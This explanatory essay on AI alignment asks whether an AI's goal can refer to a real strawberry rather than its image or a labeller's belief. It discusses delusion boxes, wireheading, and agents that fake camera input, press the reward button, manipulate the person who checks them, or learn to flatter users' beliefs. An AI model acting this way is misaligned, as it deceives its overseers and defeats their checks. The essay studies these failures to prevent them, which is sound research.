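# Can an AI's world model tell a real strawberry from a picture of one, and can its goals be aimed at the real thing?

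## What it means to aim an AI at an object and not at its appearance

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world, rather than about what an AI's sensors show or what reward it receives. People mostly want machines to achieve goals of this kind. Someone who asks for a strawberry wants the fruit, not a convincing picture of it. But an AI learns about the world through cameras and other sensors, and about what people want through their labels and rewards, all of which provide only indirect evidence of the fruit. AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, therefore has to explain how an AI's goal could be about the fruit itself rather than that evidence.

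The usual example comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on alignment. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. A human could do it with a trip to the supermarket. To teach the AI what counts as success, one person puts various objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Arbital has the labeller look straight at the scene. If she watches the webcam's feed instead, the events form a single chain:

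farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → camera image → human belief → button press

People want the strawberry on the pedestal, but every later link in the chain can occur without it. A photograph held to the lens produces the image, and a realistic plastic strawberry produces both the image and the belief that a strawberry is there. In another example from Arbital, a small robot sprouts legs, runs over to the labeller's button and presses it, which skips both the image and the belief. Targets earlier in the chain can also be wrong. "Things that come from strawberry farms" may separate the training examples just as well, but it would admit a strawberry leaf.

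The difference between aiming an AI at an object and aiming it at the object's appearance doesn't show while the AI is weak. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates this with a toy problem, which it describes as untested. The designers first restrict the AI's actions to a narrow range. Inside that range the reward equals the variable the designers care about, so an AI that pursues the reward behaves identically to one that pursues the real thing. When the range widens, some of the new actions yield reward more easily and without the real thing, so the two AIs start to behave differently. The problem is to find a training method that produces an AI that uses its wider range of actions to get more of the real thing.

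Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* deliberately narrows the task to conveying "a strawberry, and not a plastic one". It sets aside side effects, the whole of human values and philosophical puzzles about what "strawberry" ought to mean. The pedestal task also differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky's better-known strawberry problem, which Soares describes in *A central AI alignment problem*. In that problem, an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. The copying tests how capable the AI is and the stopping tests its restraint, whereas the pedestal task tests only whether the AI's goal is aimed at a real strawberry.

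### Terms

A *world model* is the part of an AI system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state will change. In the pedestal example, it represents the room and predicts that a strawberry will still be there after the light goes off. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943, before AI was a field, he described an organism that carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and uses it to try out actions before taking them.

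How far today's systems have such a thing is disputed. Quanta Magazine argued in September 2025 that generative models mostly learn "bags of heuristics", separate rules of thumb that need not agree. Its example is a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. If an AI's knowledge of strawberries were like that, with one rule for red seeded surfaces and another for supermarket punnets, it might have no single representation of a strawberry for a goal to refer to.

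A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model infers but does not observe directly. The presence of a strawberry is a latent variable when an AI infers it from a webcam's pixels. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* frames the problem as which of two lessons an AI learns from the same training picture, that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry or that something that caused the pixels is a strawberry. Only an AI that has learned the second lesson has a goal about its environment.

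A *correlate* of an object is anything else that usually accompanies it, such as its image, its packaging or the labeller's belief that the object is there.

The remaining terms come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. As a network processes the webcam's picture, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A *feature* is a unit or direction in those activations that responds to one recognisable property, so a strawberry feature would be high when the pedestal holds a strawberry and low when it holds a lemon. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. For example, they might show the network a thousand pedestals, some with strawberries and some without, and train the probe to tell the two apart. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made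 to see what effect it has. Researchers might raise the strawberry feature while the pedestal is empty and see whether the AI stops looking for fruit.

If every strawberry image in those thousand came from a real strawberry, a probe that detects real strawberries will get the same score as one that detects strawberry-like images, so a high score doesn't show which of the two a probe is detecting.

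### Utility on observations and utility on states

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent in the formal sense picks the plan with the highest expected number. What matters for the strawberry is what the function takes as its input. It can take the observation $o$, here the camera image, and return $U(o) = 1$ if the image shows a strawberry on the pedestal and 0 otherwise. Or it can take the state of the world $s$. The agent never sees $s$, so it has to average over the states that its observations leave open:

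$$\mathbb{E}[U(s) \mid o] = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, U(s)$$

Suppose the agent can either try to fetch a strawberry or hold a photograph of one to the camera lens. Fetching succeeds 80% of the time, and the camera then shows the strawberry. The photograph produces the right image 99% of the time. If the agent's utility is defined over observations, it holds up the photograph, because 0.99 is greater than 0.80. If its utility is instead defined over states of the world, it compares how likely each plan is to put a strawberry on the pedestal. That probability is 0.80 for fetching and 0 for the photograph, so the agent goes to fetch a strawberry.

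The second agent's good behaviour depends on two things that the formula leaves unstated. The first is that the agent remembers its own actions. Suppose that, in its model, one strawberry image in a thousand comes from a photograph. If the agent judges the state from the image alone, it assigns probability 0.999 to a real strawberry whenever it sees a strawberry image, even one it has just faked. The photograph plan then scores about 0.99 again, and the agent chooses it. To prevent this, $o$ must stand for the whole history, including actions, so that the agent counts having held up a photograph as evidence.

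The other is a variable. The state $s$ must contain an entry for the strawberry that is separate from the entry for its image. If the model has only one entry, roughly "strawberry in view", which both plans switch on, then a utility function on states has nothing better to refer to:

| Plan | Utility on the image | Utility on a separate strawberry variable | Utility on a merged "strawberry in view" variable |
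|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a strawberry | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hold up a photograph | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Defining the AI's goal over states instead of observations therefore helps only if its world model distinguishes a real strawberry from a picture of one and the goal refers to the real one. The main question is whether both conditions can be met.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the photograph problem a mathematical form. Their agents are idealisations with unlimited computing power that can learn any computable environment. Between the environment and the agent's inputs they placed a device, the delusion box, that the agent itself can program. If the environment sends out $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

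$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

where the program $d$ is part of the agent's own action $a_t$. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of agent would leave it that way.

A reinforcement-learning agent's utility is a reward signal that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a working box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. If the agent uses the box, its expected reward is at least $P$. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, a bound that assumes full reward in every world without a working box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.8, the fetching agent's average, the agent must be about 83% sure that a working box exists, and exploration can make it that sure.

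The goal-seeking agent is closer to the pedestal example. It judges success only from its observations, and it gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, halved for each step of delay. Faking the right observations is usually quicker than actually reaching the goal. If faking them takes one step and reaching the goal takes five, the agent will prefer the box whenever it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 16 chance of working. The reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, but the goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world, much as a photograph over the lens hides the pedestal.

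Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in an agent that tries to predict its inputs, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Of their four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from inputs it fabricates. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not all of which are full proofs.

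Researchers have long used the delusion box as a test case. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls it a precise analogy, for reinforcement learners, to the 1954 experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. The term *wireheading*, for an agent's seizing control of its own reward, comes from those experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed adding delusion boxes to ordinary reinforcement-learning environments or, better, building environments in which they arise naturally. In the same year, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* used a setting in which the true utility is a function of the state, and a "self-delusion function" converts the reward that the state merits into the reward that the agent sees.

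### Model-based utility functions

The best-known early reply to Ring and Orseau is that of the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model's internal state. In his notation $h$ is the history, $q_0$ the most probable model given that history, and $z$ a possible history of the model's internal states:

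$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

This is the expectation over states from the strawberry example, with the agent's actions included in $h$. Hibbard arrived at it partly by introspection. As he wrote, he judged that his dogs were reasonably happy in the kitchen. Since he couldn't see them, he was evaluating his mental model of them, and he had good reason to keep that model accurate.

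He worked through the idea in a small environment of three on/off variables that influence one another and repeat a cycle of seven steps, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite both readings whenever it likes, which is its delusion box. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable it cannot see. Two on/off variables cannot produce a cycle of seven, so the agent has to infer that a third exists. To guess the third variable well, it must keep watching the other two, because the occasional errors make old observations unreliable. Overwriting the readings would hide those two variables and push its guesses towards chance, so it leaves the readings alone. In a second example, where the utility refers to a variable that the agent does observe, the agent gets 0.875 per step in the long run if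 it observes honestly and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

These are two examples, and Hibbard says he offers no general proof. The agent's motive for honest observation is also limited, because it observes to get current information. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent that already had an accurate model would gain nothing from observing further.

The harder problem is connecting the utility function to the right variable. The designers write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they have to describe the variable and hope that something in the learned model matches the description. In the toy environment the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard acknowledges that in other cases none might fit, or several might. He adds that the description is matched to a variable in the agent's model,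 not to the environment itself, so the scheme depends on the model's accuracy. His 2013 note gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

For the physical world, Hibbard suggests specifications made of text, images or recordings, and he assumes that algorithms for matching them to the model will exist. Much depends on this assumption, because an image of a strawberry, given as a specification, fits the model's variable for strawberry pictures even better than its variable for strawberries. In the discussion under *Half-baked idea*, a LessWrong proposal for learning environmental goals, its author asks whether this part of Hibbard's paper ignores the main problem. The criticism is fair, since Hibbard showed what an agent would do with a goal on the right variable but left open how to find that variable in a model that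 nobody wrote by hand.

### Five views and four questions

Researchers disagree about whether and how this can be done. On the most pessimistic view, labels cannot pick out the strawberry at all, because later links in the chain fit the labels at least as well as the fruit does, and a powerful AI may have no concept that corresponds to "strawberry". More hopeful researchers expect a capable AI to learn a recognisable concept of strawberries as it learns to predict a world that contains them. They would read that concept out of the finished model and use it as the target. Others want to build the world model to be readable from the start, rather than rely on what training happens to produce. *Half-baked idea* takes this approach and would have the AI search for a model made of the kinds of things that people can easily handle, so that the model clearly distinguishes real strawberries from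 pictures of them.

A different approach starts from the sensors and looks for the object as the reason many of their readings agree, whatever form that reason takes inside the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, illustrates this in *Finding gliders in the game of life* with moving patterns in a simple grid world, and holds that the same method would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of physics. The fifth view is that nobody needs to read the model, because the right training can attach an AI's goals to objects directly.

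Experiments can help answer four questions that divide these views. Do vision models and robots tell an object from its picture? Do world models track physical state that no sensor currently detects, such as that of a strawberry behind a closed door? When researchers find a variable that seems to represent the strawberry, how can they tell whether it represents the strawberry or something correlated with it? And if they define a goal on that variable, does the agent pursue that goal, and does it continue to as it learns more and gains new ways to act?

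## The view that labels cannot pick out the object and learned concepts may be foreign to us

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote many of Arbital's articles on alignment. His view is the most pessimistic of the five, and it rests on one argument about labels and another about an AI's concepts.

### Why later links fit the labels better

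The labels in the pedestal example come from the end of the chain, where the labeller's finger meets the button. Arbital argues that concepts from late in the chain therefore predict the labels better than concepts from early in it. Strawberries usually cause the labeller's belief that one is there, so her belief already reflects the strawberry's presence, but the strawberry doesn't reflect mistakes she makes later in the chain. In one of Arbital's examples, she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor her psychology can explain that label, so to predict the labels as accurately as possible, the AI has to learn that a positive label is more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor.

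Minimum description length, a standard way of trading accuracy against simplicity, puts a size on this advantage. It adds the bits needed to write a concept down to the bits needed to correct the labels that the concept gets wrong, and prefers the lowest total. Arbital gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1,000 labelled trials include 10 plastic strawberries that the labeller accepted and 2 accidental presses. If a concept gets $k$ of $n$ labels wrong, correcting them takes about $n\,H(k/n)$ bits, where

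$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Concept | Wrong labels in 1,000 | Bits to correct them | Bits for 10,000 trials at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry is on the pedestal | 12 | 94 | 938 |
| The labeller believes a strawberry is there | 2 | 21 | 208 |
| The button is pressed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 1,000 trials, "strawberry" still wins if it is simpler than its rivals by more than the extra bits its corrections take, which is 73 bits (about nine typed characters) against the labeller's belief and 94 against the button press. It might well be, since a human mind seems far more complicated than a fruit. But the bits needed for corrections grow with the number of trials, while those needed to describe the concept stay the same. If "strawberry" is simpler than "the labeller believes it is a strawberry" by 500 bits, it loses that lead after about 6,850 trials.

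A preference for simplicity therefore delays the problem without removing it. Strengthening the preference would also penalise the details that make a concept of strawberries accurate. The AI might then learn "red object" instead, which is simpler still but wrong more often.

The strawberry may also have a smaller advantage in simplicity over the labeller's belief than it seems. Describing a human mind from scratch takes many bits, but an AI that deals with people will already have a model of the labeller for predicting what she says and does, so its goal only has to refer to that model. Arbital warns that this failure could appear late. The AI might understand only strawberries during development and come to understand the labeller afterwards, when her belief would become the better explanation of the labels.

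Cleaner data would help for a while. If someone cut open every fruit and corrected the 12 bad labels, all three concepts would fit equally well and training would favour the simplest. But once the AI is in use, it supplies its own objects, and some of them may fool whoever checks them. Arbital discusses adding another person to watch the labeller and override mistakes. It points out that the AI could model that person too, and then manipulate or bypass them.

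### Arbital's remedies

One remedy is a *conservative* AI, which would try to reach its goal through events as similar as possible to those that earned positive labels. If the strawberries in training all came from one supermarket, it would buy the same brand from the same shop. This rules out much of what a more capable AI could do. The AI could also imitate bad examples, such as the 10 plastic strawberries labeled as successes in the invented data above.

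Alternatively, the AI could notice that its labels fit several concepts and ask which one people meant. It would have to ask in words, or by describing a hypothetical case in detail, because real experiments interfere with the labels people use to tell it what they want, and so give the wrong answer. If the AI puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether plastic counts, the labeller is fooled and presses the button. If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it gets a positive label and concludes that people wanted the button pressed.

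Arbital's most specific proposal is a learning algorithm that builds an explicit causal model. The designers would tell it to find a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the labels, and forbid it to explain the labels through the labeller's mind or through force on the button. But the forbidden explanation would still predict the labels better, so the AI might reintroduce it by assigning the object a very complicated property that amounts to "looks like a strawberry to this particular person".

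To guard against this, the algorithm could check for properties of the object that belong in the model of the labeller, or training could penalise the AI for storing facts about the labeller anywhere else. The designers could also cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough. A cap most directly addresses the arithmetic above, because it stops the AI from using more bits to describe the labeller as more data arrives. But the designers would have to know when the concept was good enough, which is hard to judge from labels that also fit other concepts.

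Arbital says the problem isn't hopeless for machine learning. It proposes a toy experiment in which simulated labellers make systematic mistakes and the AI can press the button directly. At test time, the experimenters would add new regularities in the labellers' behaviour and new ways to reach the button, to imitate an AI becoming more capable.

### From labels to rewards

Yudkowsky generalized the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Point 19 is that no known method based on rewards, sensory inputs or loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) can make something inside an AI point at particular objects or events in its environment. As designed, these methods work only for goals that are fairly direct functions of the inputs and rewards. Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to the world rather than to any particular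 AI, because for any image a webcam shows, some possible world would produce the same image and be deadly to the people in it.

He accepts that a goal could come to refer to the environment by accident, as human goals at least partly did. But he claims that nobody knows how to choose what the goal will refer to.

Points 20 and 21 explain why he expects more training to make matters worse. Point 20 is that human raters make regular, predictable errors. If the labeller's errors were random, the AI couldn't predict them from what it sees on the pedestal and would gain little by modelling her mind. But if she reliably mistakes good plastic strawberries for real ones, the AI does better in training by modelling her. Point 21 contrasts beliefs with goals. If an AI expects a plastic strawberry to rot, training will correct that belief when the strawberry doesn't rot. An AI whose goal is to make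 the labeller believe she sees a real strawberry gets no such correction, because that goal did well on every training trial. More training therefore improves the AI's understanding of the world without correcting its goal.

*AGI Ruin* doesn't explain why predictable errors would be fatal and not merely harmful. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about point 20, one participant asks why. The other replies that an approximation does little harm if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. He also distinguishes whether an AI has a human-like concept from whether its planning uses that concept as a target. He expects that an AI would have the concept but would aim at the ratings, because whenever the two differed in training, pursuing the ratings would earn more reward. He thinks Yudkowsky would expect an AI neither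 to have the concept nor to aim at it.

The questioner then raises what may be the best objection to the whole argument. Early in training the AI has no clear model of its raters, so simpler lessons could shape its motives first, and some of them might survive. He also sees that, for this to work, the AI must generalise far enough from its training strawberries to recognise a new variety, but not so far that it treats all the labels as evidence about the labeller. Anyone who relies on this objection has to explain why learning would stop between those two points.

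A more recent version replaces the strawberry with honesty. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, written around the turn of 2026, describes a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes text, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic uses the model's internal state to predict the reward. The critic could learn to favour text that matches the model's beliefs, which would be honesty, or text that matches the model's estimate of what the *user* believes. The model probably makes both comparisons already, so they are about equally simple for the critic to learn, but the second predicts reward better because users sometimes reward falsehoods and punish truths.

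The author doesn't claim this describes current language models. Their training starts from human writing, which the author thinks is probably a big reason they are mostly nice, whereas the imagined critic starts from nothing. The author suggests two partial remedies: keep the AI from learning about rewards and the people who give them, or teach it good values early and stop training the critic before it starts to value reward itself. The second remedy depends on the hope, shared by the dialogue's questioner, that what an AI learns first can last.

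### The diamond maximizer

Designers who distrust labels could instead write the goal by hand. A strawberry is hard to define precisely, so Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts with the easier task of writing a program that, with unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital argues that even this goal is hard to give to an AI, because the designers don't know how the AI will describe the world. An *ontology* is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world, and *ontology identification* is the problem of finding what in the model's ontology corresponds to a thing people can name.

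The difficulty has two parts. The first is *unknown substrate*, where the designers don't know what the world is ultimately made of. They may define a carbon atom as one with six protons, and a proton in terms of quarks, but there may be something more fundamental than quarks. The second is *unknown representation*, where the designers know what diamond is but can't find where the AI's model represents it.

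AIXI, a well-known idealised agent, clearly illustrates the problem of representation. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards, and favours simple ones that have predicted well so far. The designers know what each program's output means, because it is a prediction of what the webcam will send, but they have no general way to interpret the rest of the program. One program might contain a complete atomic model of the world in an unfamiliar format. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program simulates a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had kept a count.

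Arbital then describes AIXI-atomic, a variant whose representation is readable because every hypothesis must be a universe of classical atoms, as physicists understood them around 1900. The number 6 stands for carbon, and each atom comes with a list of its bonds, so the utility function only has to count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the real universe runs on nuclear and quantum physics, which none of the agent's hypotheses can describe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the experiments is a vast computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and we don't know what it would do in ours.

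People would expect a sensible agent to decide that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and had no candidate formula for it. The problem isn't purely technical, because new concepts bring new borderline cases. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts.

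According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise from ordinary improvements in the AI's model, long before the AI discovers new physics. A realistic AI would think of a plane's wings as wings, consider atoms only when it needed to do chemistry, and reorganise its model whenever it found a more efficient one. A goal attached to one entry in the old model could then lose its object. Arbital suggests restricting the AI to hypotheses written in a causal language that people can search. A program could then look for "the cause of pictures of diamonds" and repeat the search after each change. Even so, the simplest hypothesis in that language might be a simulation of some other program, and the search would again fail to find the diamonds.

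A commenter under the article thinks the puzzle comes from writing the definition by hand. If an AI learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, it could use the same process to work out what a programmer is after its model of physics changed. The commenter adds that hardly anyone plans to specify a goal in terms of hand-coded atoms, though getting agents to care about things in the real world does seem to be a real problem. This is a good objection to the argument from unknown substrate. But it relies on learning from perceptions and labels, and the labels fit the labeller's belief better than they fit the actual strawberry. The two arguments are stronger together because the obvious way to avoid either problem runs into the other.

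### How foreign the concepts would be

*AGI Ruin* presents an extreme form of the view that an AI's concepts are foreign to us. In point 33, Yudkowsky calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale." He guesses that little inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would translate into human thought, though he also says that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about shared concepts, tried to find the single belief that separates him from Yudkowsky. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners will arrive at much the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth then worked out what he would believe if he rejected it too. In the simplest version, "strawberry" has no faithful translation into the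 AI's internal language. In the version he takes more seriously, a translation exists but is so long that designers would need great precision to install it. An AI would then be unable to follow instructions as people meant them, and interpretability would yield only rough correlates of human concepts, which fail in new situations. Wentworth wrote that a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gave Yudkowsky's side perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right.

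Yudkowsky's answer was milder than point 33. He expected an AI's concepts to match ours noticeably where they serve only to predict the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less of a match for concepts tied to actions and what those actions make possible, and much less for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was the concept "easy to understand", which an AI that never experiences effort might not have. He thought human values are heavily reflective.

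He also doubted that machine learning could reliably point an AI in any direction its builders chose, even if a reasonably short translation existed, and he guessed that more of the disagreement lay there. Wentworth replied that they probably didn't differ much on that point, because he didn't expect training to aim an AI reliably either. He hoped to set the target in other ways, such as finding the search process inside a trained AI and redirecting it. About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to the concept "easy to understand" and agreed that an AI wouldn't use it as people do. But he would first give a powerful AI jobs in science and engineering, which he thinks shouldn't need many reflective concepts.

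So each man thought they disagreed about something on which the other saw little disagreement. Their exchange is fairly encouraging about the concepts needed for the pedestal task. A reply in the same thread lists "apple" among the concepts that are not reflective, and "strawberry" surely belongs with it. If Yudkowsky's 2024 answer is right, a capable AI probably has something close to our concept of a strawberry, and the harder part is getting its goal to refer to that concept instead of to the labeller's belief.

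Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the larger case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Chapter 4 is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and one of the questions in their *Resources for Chapter 4* is why an AI trained to be helpful would come to want the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training to growing a plant. A gardener provides water, soil and light without knowing much about DNA. AI engineers know even less about how a model's billions of numbers produce its behaviour than biologists know about how genes produce an organism's.

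*What Values May an AI Learn?* takes a more moderate position on foreign concepts. Researchers have found recognisable features in neural networks, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but many features remain unreadable. The author leaves open whether the methods are still too crude or the networks divide up the world differently, and is more worried that the critic will learn a messy patchwork of patterns that happen to predict reward. A commenter on the post adds that whatever pushes an AI towards human-like concepts acts mainly on its model of the world, which has to predict something as rich as a camera image. The critic has to predict only a single number, so it is under much less pressure to learn a clean concept, although it does have to build its predictions out of the model's concepts.

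Shared concepts might still fail to settle cases that nobody considered when forming them. Conitzer argues that even an obedient superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, because it would probably have options that no human had imagined. If an AI could assemble a berry cell by cell, without a plant, someone would have to decide whether it counted as a strawberry, which people who label supermarket fruit have never had to do.

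## The view that a learned world model can be read and its concept of the object used as the target

If a capable AI ends up with a concept of strawberries much like ours, as John Wentworth expects, designers may not need labels to teach it one. They could define the goal in terms of the variable that represents strawberries in its world model. For this to work, people would have to find that variable and match it to their own concept, and the AI's planning would have to respond to the variable.

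### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) named the matching problem in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an expected-utility maximiser who predicts the world with a network of causes and effects. Almost everything she cares about, including trees, cars and other people, is a latent variable that she infers from observations of light and sound. Even a strawberry in plain view is a latent variable. Her utility therefore depends on the true value of a variable in her own model, not on her estimate of it.

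A person's utility can be written as $u(\Lambda^{H})$, where $\Lambda^{H}$ is the variable in her model. The AI's model contains only its own variables, $\Lambda^{AI}$, so the AI needs a function $f$ that translates them into hers, and a goal of the form $u(f(\Lambda^{AI}))$. The pointers problem is to say when such an $f$ exists and what would make it the right one.

Some things a person values may have no counterpart in the AI's world model. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no variable in an accurate model corresponds to it. Adopting the person's model doesn't solve the problem, because that model may predict badly. If the AI keeps its own model, it can't evaluate the person's utility function until somebody specifies how to translate its variables into the AI's model.

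Wentworth argues that asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, mostly taken from news reports, and asks them to rank the worlds. People mark down a world when they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI learns that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. The AI could ask them to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict the results of those actions. Some actions might not fit the concepts people have, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted the concepts of a premodern thinker.

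A strawberry is a much easier case than a ghost. Wentworth's example of an easy case is a tree. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. If a concept helps people predict things, it should also help anyone else who has to predict the same things.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell turned this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, as long as Bob's latent explains everything the two sets have in common.

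Alice can be sure if and only if her latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that $\Lambda$ also explains everything the two sets have in common, so that once $\Lambda$ is known, one set gives no further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

*Redundancy* means that either set is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, up to a small error $\epsilon$:

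$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X$. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. The molecules in two distant chunks of the gas are related only through their shared temperature, and either chunk is enough to measure it.

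Ripeness can play the same role for a strawberry. Suppose that several cameras surround the pedestal, that the strawberry is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, and that each view independently shows the right colour 90% of the time. Split the views into two equal groups, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Mediation then holds exactly, because the views are independent once the ripeness is fixed. Redundancy depends on how many views each group contains. The theorem also limits how much uncertainty about ripeness can remain for someone who knows Bob's latent, and in this example the limit is $2\epsilon$:

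| Views in each group | Uncertainty about ripeness after one group (bits) | Most that can remain given Bob's latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |

Before anyone looks, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the strawberry is ripe. The theorem guarantees almost nothing with one view per group, but with five, any latent that explains what the two groups have in common must nearly determine whether the strawberry is ripe. Each group of five reveals the ripeness, so ripeness is part of what the groups share, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share.

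No weaker conditions would suffice. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ explains whatever it shares with $X_2$. If Alice's latent must be a function of whichever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same reasoning, of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees that the information is in the AI's model, but not that any one variable carries it. If Bob's latent is five raw images, for example, ripeness is very nearly a function of it, but somebody still has to build the image classifier that computes that function. Wentworth and Lorell have an informal reason to expect that a single variable will carry the information. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the observations share, so a system with limited room to pass information along should tend to represent it. That seems plausible for an efficient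 learner, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in 2024, shows what can happen when they only nearly agree. In its example, a channel is built to carry a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other a chance of about $2^{-50}$ of being right, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

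Commenters questioned whether this is a defect, since the two agents believe they live in very different worlds. An AI and a person who have both seen plenty of strawberries probably don't differ in that way. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a limit on how far apart the latents can be when they are constructed in one specific way. They call the limit mediocre, and it loosens as the number of variables rises.

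### Strawberries and good copies

Now suppose that a single red lamp lights the pedestal, so that an unripe strawberry looks ripe in every view. The strawberry's apparent redness under that lamp is common to all the views. It meets both conditions, but ripeness no longer does, because ripeness can't be determined from any number of views.

A good copy also makes "real strawberry" fail the redundancy condition. Suppose that 10% of the strawberry-like objects that reach the pedestal are plastic, and that the plastic ones fool every camera. However many views the AI collects, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the object is real. "Thing that looks like a strawberry" still passes both conditions, so if the cameras are the only source of evidence, the theorem guarantees a translation for that variable, which is the wrong one.

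The result depends on the kind of evidence. Let $X_1$ be what the object looks like when cut open, and $X_2$ be whether it has gone mouldy after two weeks. Either observation is nearly enough to distinguish fruit from plastic, and if their details are otherwise unrelated, "real strawberry" becomes a natural latent. The conditions therefore separate a strawberry from a good copy only if the AI has at least two sources of evidence that can each distinguish them.

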